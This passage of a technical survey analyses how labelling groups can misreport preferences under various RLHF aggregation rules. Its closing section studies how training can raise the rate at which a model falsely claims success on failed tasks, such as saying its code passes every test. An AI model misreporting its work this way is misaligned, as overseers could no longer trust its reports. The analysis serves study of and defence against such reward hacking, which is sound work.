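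With true sizes (4, 5, 3), an honest provider picks model 2, which the humour group likes best. When group 1 claims 8 members, the provider picks model 3 instead, and the value to each member of the humour group drops from 1 to 0.19. Full training under a KL penalty would have changed the policy gradually, so the gains are this large partly because the provider chooses among so few models.

Less polarised preferences did not remove the incentive to misreport. In a final game, two of the groups had mixed preferences. Group 1, with two members, valued harmlessness four times as much as helpfulness, and group 2, with three members, had the opposite weights. (A table caption swaps the two groups, but the numbers fit the description in the text.) By claiming to have four members, group 1 raised its valuation from 1.03 to 1.60, while welfare fell from 3.01 to 2.71.

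The experiments show that a group can benefit from simple lies with reward models and language models that people use. They are weaker evidence of how much it would gain in a real training run, because only one group lied at a time and the researchers tried only two kinds of lie. LLaMA2-7B is also old and small. A stronger model might produce better compromise answers, which would change both the conflict between the groups and the gain from exaggerating it.

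### Newer evidence on false or unreliable reports

Two papers from 2026 measure how much faulty preference data changes what a provider learns, although neither involves strategic lying. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing RLHF data, and the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Many verdicts were evidently close enough for a modest group of annotators to decide, and a group that lied could exploit the same close calls.

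In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the preference labels used to train reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half. A small group that falsified its labels at random would therefore do limited damage, but a strategic group could do more by choosing which labels to falsify. The reward models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers, the usual check on their quality, hardly changed. A provider that relied on this check could lose half the reward signal without noticing.

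## Do other ways of combining rewards remove the incentive?

The objectives discussed so far all add up the groups' rewards, so a group can end up with almost nothing if the others outweigh it. Some researchers have proposed objectives that protect such groups, but these give groups a reason to misreport in a different way. When a provider gives priority to whichever group is worst off, a group gains by seeming harder to satisfy than it is.

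### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model fitted to everyone's judgements serves a small group with unusual preferences badly. They replace it with one reward model per group and follow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which favours the outcome whose worst-off member does best. The provider maximises

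min_i E_π[r_i'(x)] − λ KL(π‖π0).

At each step, their max-min algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy on that group's reward alone. They tested it on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. With ten majority users for every minority user, a model trained on one pooled reward beat the original model in only 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. The max-min model won 60% of them, and it also did slightly better on the majority's preferences.

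The max-min objective does not include group sizes, so a group gains nothing by inflating its membership. But it can gain by subtracting a constant from all its rewards. This does not change the outcome under a weighted sum, but under max-min it makes the group look worse off, so the provider favours it more. Comparisons between responses cannot reveal such a shift, so max-min requires rewards to be normalised even when every group reports honestly.

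### Maximising the product

Nash welfare is the product of the groups' valuations, each raised to the power of the group's weight. Maximising it is the same as maximising Σ_i w_i ln v_i, so raising one group's valuation from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising an equally weighted group's from 0.4 to 0.8. The objective favours groups that are badly off, but less strictly than max-min.

Under both max-min and Nash welfare, the reports also determine how much each group counts. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to minimize the total, which puts weight on the groups that are doing worst. Under Nash welfare, a small change in the policy has the same effect on the objective as on a weighted sum with weights w_i/v_i, so a group that halves its apparent valuation v_i doubles its weight.

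### One example under four objectives

Suppose the two hospitals face a prompt with two possible responses, a detailed one (D) and an easy one (E). Group 1 values D at 1 and E at 0.5, group 2 values D at 0 and E at 1, and the groups have equal weight. If D has probability p, the groups' valuations are (1 + p)/2 and 1 − p.

- Max-min without a penalty makes the two valuations equal, which happens at p = 1/3.
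- The product is (1 − p²)/2, so Nash welfare gives p = 0.
- The weighted totals are 1 for D and 1.5 for E. With a KL penalty of strength 0.5 and a uniform reference model, D is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 times as likely as E, so p = 0.269.

Suppose group 1 reports (1, 0). Its reported valuation is p and group 2's is 1 − p, so max-min and Nash welfare both choose p = 1/2. The weighted totals tie at 1, so the KL-regularised policy stays at the reference model, which also has p = 1/2. Under each objective, group 1's true valuation becomes 0.75 and group 2's becomes 0.5.

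| Objective | Group 1 if honest | Group 2 if honest | Group 1's gain from reporting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.731 | 0.116 |
| Nash welfare | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum, no penalty, ties split evenly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Max-min has the smallest gain because it already treats group 1 best when everyone reports honestly. Adding the KL penalty that Chakraborty and colleagues use changes the max-min row only when λ exceeds about 1.44.

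### Overdoing the lie

With more than two responses, a group can exaggerate so much that it does worse than if it were honest. In the running example, group 1 values A, B and C at (1, 0.4, 0) and group 2 at (0, 0.7, 1). If both are honest, max-min without a penalty gives A 23% of the time and B 77%, and each group's valuation is 0.538. If group 1 reports (1, 0, 0), the provider concludes that B is worthless to group 1 and replaces it with C, which group 2 likes better. The model then gives A and C half the time each, and group 1's valuation falls to 0.5. If group 1 instead reports 0.31 for B, the model still gives the compromise B, but less often, and group 1's valuation rises to 0.568.

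The best lie is just above 0.3, the point where B would drop out and the two groups' reported rewards add up to 1 for every response. Group 1 therefore needs a good estimate of group 2's rewards to find this point, whereas under a KL penalty it needs to know only its own average reward. The point is also 0.3 under Nash welfare, where reporting 0.31 raises group 1's valuation from 0.5 to about 0.565.

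This makes the incentive easy to miss in testing. An and Du describe a similar problem with auctions designed by neural networks. Developers search for each bidder's most profitable lie, and a weak search understates how much bidders can gain by lying. A provider that tested max-min only with the most extreme report would find a loss of 0.038 and might wrongly call the rule safe.

Both fairness objectives do limit the damage to an honest group. With n equally weighted groups, the maximum rule and no divergence penalty, an honest group always gets at least 1/n:

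- *Max-min.* The provider could draw at random among the n reported favourites. Since rewards are never negative, this gives every group a reported valuation of at least 1/n, and the max-min policy cannot have a lower minimum.
- *Nash welfare.* Moving a little probability to the honest group's favourite response x cannot raise the objective at the optimum, so Σ_j r_j'(x)/v_j ≤ n, with each v_j computed from the reports. The honest group's own term is 1/v_i, so v_i is at least 1/n.

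With two groups, the honest group keeps at least 0.5, so in the running example group 1 cannot get more than 0.571 by lying. Pure reward maximisation does not guarantee the honest group any such minimum.

Under the maximum rule, even groups that value every response at 1 or 0 have a reason to lie with max-min, though not with a weighted sum and a KL penalty. Suppose group 1 approves of A and B, group 2 only of B, and group 3 only of C. If all three report honestly, max-min gives B and C half the time each, so group 1 gets 0.5. If group 1 claims to approve only of A, max-min gives each response a third of the time. Group 1 then gets 0.667, because it also values B, which the provider still supplies to satisfy group 2.

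### The same lie in bargaining theory

Economists found this weakness decades ago in Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of two people's gains over what each would get without an agreement. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two people who divide a single good and report their own utility functions. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, explains that the solution gives less to a risk-averse person, who is content with a small share because their utility rises quickly at first and then flattens. If the rules permit only risk-averse or risk-neutral reports, each person's best strategy is to claim to be risk-neutral, so they split the good equally.

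In one of Gómez's examples, the more risk-averse person gets a third of the goods under honest reporting but half by claiming to be risk-neutral. Group 1 does much the same when it reports (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.5), which hides how content it would be with its second choice.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended the analysis to several goods and a wider class of bargaining solutions. It showed that the reporting game has equilibria in which people end up with what they would have bought in a market with equal incomes. Gómez credits Sobel with recognising the importance of guaranteeing each person at least half of their maximum reported utility, which is the 1/n floor for two groups. When Gómez allowed reports that were not risk-averse, there was no longer a single best strategy. Many outcomes became possible in equilibrium, and whoever could commit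 to a report first had an advantage.

A provider could copy the bargaining solution more closely by multiplying the groups' gains over the reference model. This removes the incentive to lie in the two-response example. No policy improves on the reference model for both groups, so training leaves the model unchanged and group 1 gets 0.75 by reporting honestly. With three responses, the incentive returns. In the running example, group 1 gets 0.490 if it reports honestly and 0.512 if it reports 0.31 for B.

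### What Gibbard and Hylland proved

An and Du note that a provider can use payments to make a rule strategyproof if the rule satisfies a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Without payments, two theorems greatly limit which rules can be strategyproof.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers rules that turn voters' rankings into a lottery over the options. A policy is such a lottery, with responses as the options. Voters rank all the options without ties and care about expected utility, and the theorem covers every possible utility function. Gibbard proves that any strategyproof rule is a random mixture of two types: unilateral rules, which depend on only one voter's ranking, and duple rules, which can choose only between two options fixed in advance. If there are at least three options and a strategyproof rule never picks one that everybody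 ranks below another, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and picks that voter's favourite.

Unlike a ranking, a reward model includes how strongly a group prefers one response to another. Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that this extra information does not help. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. It assumes at least three options and utilities that run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for a unique favourite, with any values in between. It also requires unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same favourite, that option must win with certainty. Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

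The proof starts with a case where group 1's favourite is A, group 2's favourite is C, and group 2 values A at 0.99. If group 2 named A as its favourite, unanimity would guarantee A. Reporting honestly must therefore give group 2 an expected value of at least 0.99, so nearly all the probability must go to A and C. Group 1 wants A's share of that probability to be as large as possible, so the share cannot depend on anything in group 1's report beyond its favourite. The rest of the proof extends this fixed split to all other preferences.

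Hylland's theorem still applies when reports are bounded. The maximum and sum rules fix the scale on which groups report their preferences, but a group can still hold any preference between lotteries. Sun and colleagues also allow reward models whose lowest reward is above 0. The theorem still applies, because a rule for combining rewards that is strategyproof for all allowed reports must also be strategyproof for the reports the theorem covers.

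### The price of a random draw

In fine-tuning, random dictatorship means drawing one group with probability proportional to its weight and giving the response it reports as its favourite. The provider can draw once before training or separately for each response, and expected valuations are the same either way. A group's report matters only when that group is drawn, and the group then gets the response it named, so honesty is best. This requires public weights. Otherwise, group 1 in the running example would raise its valuation from 0.5 to 0.667 by claiming twice its true size.

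The drawback of random dictatorship is that it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In the running example, honest reports lead to A and C half the time each. The groups' valuations then add up to 1, compared with 1.03 before any training and 1.1 if B were chosen. If both groups valued B at 0.7, both would prefer a guaranteed B to the draw, which is worth only 0.5 to each. Dutta and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 1,000 voters all have different favourites but share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never picks. Gibbard proves that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another one must let a single fixed voter decide everything.

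Ties cause a further problem. When a group has several favourites, the provider must choose among them without missing a chance to please another group. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

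### Ways around the theorems

Some restrictions on preferences allow a compromise. If responses differ only along one line, such as length, and each group prefers those closer to its ideal, the provider can choose the median ideal without giving any group a reason to misreport. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier result of theirs that the random dictatorship result applies again when the options vary in two or more dimensions, as a language model's answers surely do.

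Another restriction assumes that groups cannot perceive very small differences in utility. Dutta and colleagues construct a strategyproof rule for two voters and three options when any two different utilities are at least η apart. If both voters value the compromise at 0.5 or more, it can win with probability up to η/(1 + η). On a five-point scale, η is 0.25, so this probability is at most 20%. Two groups that both value the compromise at 0.75 would then get 0.55 each instead of 0.5, still far from 0.75. Both the groups' reports and their true preferences must fit the scale. As η shrinks, any convergent sequence of strategyproof and unanimous rules approaches a random dictatorship.

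A provider can also give up unanimity. Using a KL penalty already does this, because every response keeps some probability. Suppose the provider draws a group at random and trains the policy that this group likes best within a fixed KL limit. Because the limit is fixed, the group gains nothing by exaggerating, so the rule is strategyproof if weights are public. The average of the groups' policies also stays within the limit because the KL divergence is convex. But compromises still lose probability. With a limit of 0.3 in the running example, B's probability falls from 33% to 26%, and the groups' total valuation ends slightly below that of the reference model.

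If the limit is on the chi-squared divergence, the same idea leads back to a weighted sum. Under a chi-squared penalty that keeps every response, a group's report affects its valuation only through its covariance with the group's true rewards under the reference model. Suppose the provider rescales every report to have a standard deviation of 1 under π0, in place of the maximum or sum rule. Then

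effect of group i's report on its own valuation = (w_i/(2λ)) · σ_i · corr(r_i, r_i'),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of its true rewards. The correlation is highest when the report is true, so honesty is a best report whatever the others do. In the running example with λ = 1.5, group 1 gets 0.468 if it is honest and 0.456 if it reports (1, 0, 0).

This rule works without payments and uses the full reward models. But when most responses are rare, choosing λ so that every response is kept again allows very little training. The rule might suit choosing among a short list of candidate answers.

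### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback drops reward scores and looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. Without a penalty, and with each voter's preferences given by a ranking, this policy is the result of maximal lotteries, a voting rule that randomizes among options when none beats all the others. If one response wins a majority against every other, making it a Condorcet winner, the rule gives it probability 1. Brandt, Lederer and Romen, in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, point out that by Gibbard's theorem no strategyproof rule always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists, so voters can sometimes manipulate maximal lotteries.

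Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each response beats one other and loses to one other by two to one, so the maximal lottery chooses each with probability 1/3. If group 1 values A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, its expected value is 0.6. If it misreports B as its favorite, B beats both A and C and is chosen with certainty, which raises group 1's expected value to 0.8.

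A KL penalty keeps every response possible, so the argument about Condorcet winners no longer applies directly. Lying is still beneficial if the penalty is weak enough, because the trained policy is then close to the corresponding maximal lottery both with and without the lie. Gibbard's theorem does not show how often a lie would help under a realistic penalty, or by how much. An and Du's 2026 review still lists incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

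## What changes when people report comparisons or whole policies?

So far, each group has given the provider a finished reward model. In most RLHF, labellers only choose between pairs of responses, so they can't set rewards directly and control only which responses they pick and how consistently. Other proposals let each group submit a complete policy.

### How choices become a reward

Suppose a share μ of the labels on a pair of responses favours x over y. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap d = r(x) − r(y) means that x wins with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The provider looks for the gap that makes the observed labels most likely, so it maximises

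μ ln σ(d) + (1 − μ) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative is μ − σ(d), so the best fit has σ(d) = μ, which gives d = ln(μ/(1 − μ)).

A labeller who picks x 73% of the time therefore gets a fitted gap of 1, and one who picks it 95% of the time gets a gap of about 3. The formula treats more consistent choices as a stronger preference. A labeller whose true gap is 1 can therefore triple the fitted gap by picking x 95% of the time, and no single label looks false. If the labeller always picks x, the fitted gap grows without limit unless the provider also penalises large rewards.

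The effect on the final model depends on how the provider combines the labels. Suppose nine labellers are indifferent between x and y, and a tenth has a true reward gap of 1 in favour of x. If the provider fits a separate reward for each labeller and averages them, honest answers give a gap of 0.1. The tenth labeller can raise this to 0.69 by picking x 999 times in 1,000, and can raise it further by picking x even more often. If the provider pools all the labels and fits one reward, honest answers give a gap of 0.09, and the tenth labeller can raise it to at most 0.20.

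### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Pooling labellers' choices limits each labeller's influence but creates another reason to lie. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

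Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero for each response x shows why. Apart from a small term that keeps the rewards finite, the best fit satisfies

Σ_y σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y p(x, y),

where p(x, y) is the share of labels that favour x over y. The left side rises with r(x), so a response with more wins gets a higher fitted reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. A low-income student who understood the Borda count could pick the grant information in every comparison, even against answers she liked better.

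In the running example, let group 1 have 11 members and group 2 have 10, and let everyone always pick the response they prefer. A response gets two points for each member who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second.

| Group 1's reported ranking | Group 2's reported ranking | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | C, B, A (honest) | 22 | 21 | 20 | A |
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 22 | 31 | 10 | B |
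| A, C, B | B, C, A | 22 | 20 | 21 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 22 | 10 | 31 | C |

Group 2 gains 0.7 by claiming to prefer the compromise B to its real favourite, C. Group 1 can then make A win again by ranking B below C, the response it actually likes least. But if group 2 goes back to honest answers, C wins and group 1 gets nothing. In every row, one of the groups would do better by changing its report. Both groups need to reverse their true order here, which no group needs to do under range voting with three candidates.

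### When labellers can misreport only the direction of a preference

A labeller can misreport the direction of a preference, by picking the worse response, or its intensity, by picking the better one more consistently than their true preference warrants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the setting it studies, labellers benefit only from misreporting intensity.

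When each question has two options, a provider can fit a model to labellers' pooled choices and have it pick each option with the fitted probability. Everyone's expected welfare is then provably the same as if the provider drew a labeller at random for each question and followed that labeller's choice.

Suppose a labeller has a share s of the labels and prefers one option by a gap g. An honest labeller picks that option with probability σ(g). Always picking it raises the option's chance by s(1 − σ(g)) and the labeller's expected reward by

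s · g · (1 − σ(g)).

This is positive for every gap above 0, so the labeller always benefits from exaggerating. For a labeller with a tenth of the labels and a gap of 1, the gain is 0.027. The gain never exceeds about 0.28 s. It is small when the options are nearly equal, because little is at stake, and when the labeller strongly prefers one of them, because honest answers are already consistent.

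If honest labellers always pick the option they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it, so they cannot exaggerate that strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this deterministic limit the method becomes "voting by issues". Each question has its own vote, and an extra vote for an option never lowers its chance of being chosen. A labeller's welfare is a sum over questions, and an honest vote maximises each term, so the rule is strategyproof. For labellers who sometimes pick the option they like less, the distance from this limit shrinks exponentially as their choices become more consistent.

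Full exaggeration leads to the same rule, because a labeller who exaggerates without limit also ends up always picking the preferred option.

This result is compatible with the Borda example, where everyone's choices were also fully consistent but reversing a preference could still help, because the trained models face different choices. In the Borda example, the model chose among three responses, so labels comparing B and C affected whether it chose A. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the model answers the same two-option questions as the labellers, in the same proportions. Group 2 would gain nothing there by picking B over C, since this would only make the model choose B more often when the alternative was C.

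The theorem also assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, that nobody is exactly indifferent on any question, and that the provider does not optimise the model further against the fitted reward. Ordinary RLHF training of a chatbot that writes its own answers violates at least the assumptions about two-option questions and further optimisation.

### One reward per labeller, combined by a median

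Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers who care about the final policy, in a setting where the provider keeps each labeller's labels separate. Each labeller answers a fixed set of n comparisons. The labeller's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, such as its length or level of detail, and the weights form a parameter vector θ_i. Honest labellers answer at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for their true θ_i. To misreport, a labeller chooses a false vector before the labels are drawn and answers with the probabilities for that vector instead.

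The definition excludes changing individual labels after seeing their randomly drawn values. Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted to keep such changes separate from strategy, because a labeller who makes them might only be correcting an unlucky draw.

Two small examples prove that existing methods are not strategyproof. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Labeller 1's true vector is (1, 0), so they value a at 0.5 and b at 0.75.

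- *Maximising the sum.* Labeller 2's vector is (0, 1). Honest totals are 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If labeller 1 reports (1, −1), the total for a falls to 0.5 and b wins.
- *Max-min.* Labeller 2's vector is (1/2, 1/2). Honest reports lead to a, which gives both labellers 0.5. If labeller 1 reports (1, −1), a seems worthless to them, and the provider switches to b.

The max-min example holds as stated if the provider must pick a single response. If the provider can randomise, it gives b four sevenths of the time after the lie. Labeller 1 then gets 0.64 instead of 0.75, but still gains from lying.

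In the worst case for welfare, described earlier, the honest labellers all have mild preferences. With k labellers, each honest vector has only 1/(k − 1) of the permitted length, so a liar who reports a full-length vector just outweighs all the others together. The damage is therefore greatest when the provider allows reports much stronger than people's typical preferences.

Strict strategyproofness can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the voting theorems from the previous section to show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. The worst case resembles Dutta and colleagues' example of voters who agree only on their second choice. In this version, the second choice is worth almost as much as a favourite. The proof is sound for methods that pick one response without randomising. It has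 a gap for methods that randomise, because it assigns only one set of rewards to each ranking, while Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for every set of rewards that fits the ranking. Hylland's theorem fills this gap for methods that satisfy unanimity.

Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up exact strategyproofness. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It has four steps:

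1. Fit a parameter vector to each labeller's choices separately.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, containing the vectors that the data do not rule out.
3. Combine the labellers' vectors by taking the median of each coordinate.
4. Score each policy by its worst result over all the medians that the confidence sets allow, and choose the policy with the best score.

Suppose three labellers assign weights of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 to the level of detail. The median is positive, at 0.2, so the provider makes the model as detailed as it can. If the third labeller reports −5 instead, the median stays at 0.2, whereas the mean would fall from 0.2 to −1.3 and reverse the decision. With perfect estimates, only the sign of each median matters, and no labeller can change a sign in their favour by lying.

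This argument assumes that the provider can set each feature independently of the others, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption. The assumption fails in the running example if the features are the three responses, because their probabilities must add up to 1. It would also fail for features such as detail and brevity, because adding detail usually makes a response longer.

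With limited data, the estimate of a weak preference can have the wrong sign, so a labeller may exaggerate to prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a labeller gains at most a constant times κ_i √(d/n) from lying, ignoring logarithmic terms, where κ_i is larger when the labeller's comparisons give less information about some possible policies. Quadrupling the number of comparisons, n, halves this bound. Exaggeration that keeps the signs correct does not weaken their welfare guarantee.

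Under the welfare guarantee, the loss shrinks roughly as √(d/k) + k√(d/n), so the policy approaches the best one with many labellers and enough data. But the proof assumes that the median and mean of many labellers' weights are close together, which is false for skewed preferences. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, so average welfare is highest with as much of the feature as possible. But the median is −0.1, so the method provides as little as possible, however many labellers take part. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration because it leaves out how strongly people feel, but this also leaves out strong preferences that are real.

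### Giving accurate labellers more weight

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) lets the provider adjust the labellers' weights over many rounds. In each round, labellers report how likely response x is to be better than response y. The provider averages the reports by weight, trains a policy, and learns from customers' experience which response was better. It then multiplies each labeller's weight by 1 − α · (average squared error), where α is a small step size.

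A labeller who believes that x is better with probability b and reports q expects a squared error of (q − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest at q = b. If b = 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. Honest reporting therefore gives the highest expected weight. Hao and Duan also prove that, over T rounds, the total squared error exceeds the best single labeller's by an amount that grows only as √T. With a simple average or a median, the excess can grow in proportion to T.

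Their simulations used Reddit posts and summaries, with randomly generated preferences. With five labellers and 100 rounds, the weights came to match the labellers' accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* extends the approach to rounds in which the provider collects feedback from only some labellers and keeps the √T rate.

In their proof of honesty, Hao and Duan assume that labellers want as much weight as possible over time, but Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labellers care about what the model does. The proof also covers a labeller's weight rather than their share of the total weight, which affects their influence. The method needs an outside fact to score reports against. Customers can show which summary was more useful, but no such fact settles whether a research hospital or a children's hospital should get the answer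 it prefers. The method therefore suits disagreements about facts better than conflicts of interest.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to the choices. As *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) explains, it uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood with an implicit reward of

β ln(π(x)/π0(x))

for each response, where β plays the role of the penalty strength λ. The same derivation as before shows that for a single pair, with a share μ of labels favouring x, the fitted policy satisfies

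π(x)/π(y) = (π0(x)/π0(y)) · (μ/(1 − μ))^(1/β).

A small β therefore amplifies any imbalance in the labels. Suppose the reference model gives x and y equal probability, β is 0.1 and the labels are evenly split. If a group changes 5 labels in every 100 from y to x, the model produces x 88% of the time instead of 50%. When β is 1, the model produces x in proportion to its share of the labels, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting.

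With more than two responses, DPO fits its implicit reward using the same equations that led to the Borda count. If the pairs are uniformly random and the policy can take any form, the ratio π(x)/π0(x) ranks responses by their Borda count. The reversals in the earlier table therefore shift the implicit rewards in the same way, but for moderate β they change the policy's probabilities gradually instead of switching the winner.

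If every label on a pair favours x, DPO drives the probability of y towards zero relative to x for any β. A KL penalty on bounded rewards prevents this. If only one group labels a pair, it could remove a response this way. Hao and Duan train their model with DPO, but their proof of honesty covers labellers who want weight, so it does not show that DPO is safe from labellers who want a particular policy.

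### When groups submit policies

The implicit reward also shows what happens when a group submits a policy π_i instead of a reward model. Any policy that gives every response some probability is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward

r_i(x) = λ ln(π_i(x)/π0(x)) + c_i,

where c_i is any constant. The provider can therefore convert the submitted policies into rewards, add them up by weight and train with the same λ. If the weights add up to 1, the result is

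π(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(x)/λ) ∝ π0(x) · Π_i (π_i(x)/π0(x))^(w_i) = Π_i π_i(x)^(w_i).

The constants disappear when the provider rescales the probabilities, and the reference model cancels, so the trained policy is a geometric mixture of the submitted ones. The provider could instead use the ordinary average, Σ_i w_i π_i(x). The geometric mixture is the policy π that minimizes the weighted sum of KL(π‖π_i), while the average minimizes the weighted sum of KL(π_i‖π).

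Suppose an honest group submits the policy it would get by training alone. In the running example with λ = 0.5, group 1 would submit probabilities of about (0.70, 0.21, 0.09) for A, B and C, and group 2 would submit (0.08, 0.33, 0.59). The table gives group 1's true valuation when each group has a weight of one half and group 2 is honest.

| Group 1's submitted policy | Geometric mixture | Average |
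|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.21, 0.09), honest | 0.464 | 0.495 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.732 | 0.597 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.605 |

In the geometric mixture, a probability near zero works as a veto. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a very large negative number, so the converted reward has no lower limit. A group with little weight can also veto a response, but it must submit a smaller probability. With a weight of 0.1, a submitted probability of one in ten billion cuts a response's share to a tenth before rescaling. If both groups veto everything except their favourites, they compete to submit the smaller probabilities. If they both submit exact zeros, every response has probability zero and the mixture is undefined.

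The provider can stop the vetoes by limiting how much the ratio π_i(x)/π0(x) may vary between responses. If the largest ratio is at most e^(1/λ) times the smallest, the converted rewards differ by at most 1, as under the maximum rule. Group 1's honest policy above is exactly at this limit. With the limit in place, the earlier results for a KL penalty apply, including the all-or-nothing best report.

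When the submitted policies are averaged, group i's submission adds w_i Σ_x π_i(x) r_i(x) to its valuation, and the rest of its valuation doesn't depend on what it submits. The group therefore does best by putting all the probability on its favourite response, whatever the others submit. If every group does this, the result is the random dictatorship of the previous section, and compromises are lost in the same way.

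### Token auctions

Duetting and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), combine policies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their agents are parties such as advertisers, each with its own language model. In the notation of *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), each agent supplies a distribution p_i over the next token and a single number b_i as a bid. An auction returns a combined distribution q(b, p) and charges the agents.

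Duetting and colleagues assume little about the agents' preferences. They prove that natural requirements on incentives force the combination rule to be monotone in the bids, so that raising a bid moves the output in the bidder's favour. Conversely, any monotone rule allows payments like those in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid. They tried rules inspired by the KL divergence and by RLHF training, and report promising results from a language model steered through its prompts.

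The format requires agents to bid on every token. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out how much communication this takes and proposes that advertisers bid on the finished output instead.

The incentive results cover only the bids, which agents use to influence the output in this auction, and not false distributions. If the output is an average weighted by bids, an agent that values each token by its own reward would submit its favourite token alone. An agent that wants a mixture may also lie. Suppose two agents bid equally, and one wants a brand name to appear with probability 60% while the other wants 20%. Honest distributions give 40%. If the first agent submits 100% instead, the average is the 60% it wanted, as in the library example.

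## Can the policy being trained gain by misreporting?

A language model in training also reports on its own work. For example, a coding assistant may say that its program passes every test, or a research assistant may say that it read in full the ten papers it summarised. If the reward depends partly on such statements, a false one can receive a higher reward than an honest one. The policy "gains" from a false report only in the sense that training makes the report more frequent, which requires no intention to deceive.

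### The odds of a false report

When a model has failed at a task, two complete outputs can contain the same failed work but report it differently. Output f claims success, while output h admits the failure. On average, f earns Δ more reward than h. If Δ is positive, however small, pure reward maximisation gives h zero probability.

With a KL penalty, each output's trained probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/λ), so the odds of f against h are

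π(f)/π(h) = (π0(f)/π0(h)) · exp(Δ/λ).

Suppose the reference model falsely claims success in 1% of its failures, Δ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. The odds of a false claim start at 1 to 99. Training multiplies them by e^5 ≈ 148, to about 1.5 to 1, so the trained model makes a false claim in about 60% of its failures. The table gives the rate after training for other cases with λ = 0.1.

| Δ | Starting rate 0.01% | Starting rate 1% | Starting rate 10% |
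|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 69% | 99.6% | 99.96% |

These rates describe the ideal optimum. In real training, a rare false report may spread slowly at first. If the model misreports in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of eight-attempt batches contain at least one false report.

The provider can reduce Δ by catching false reports. Suppose a claim of success earns 1 if the evaluator believes it and 0 if the evaluator finds it false, while an admission of failure earns 0.5. If the evaluator catches a share q of false claims, Δ is (1 − q) − 0.5. The evaluator therefore has to catch more than half of false claims for training to favour admitting failure.

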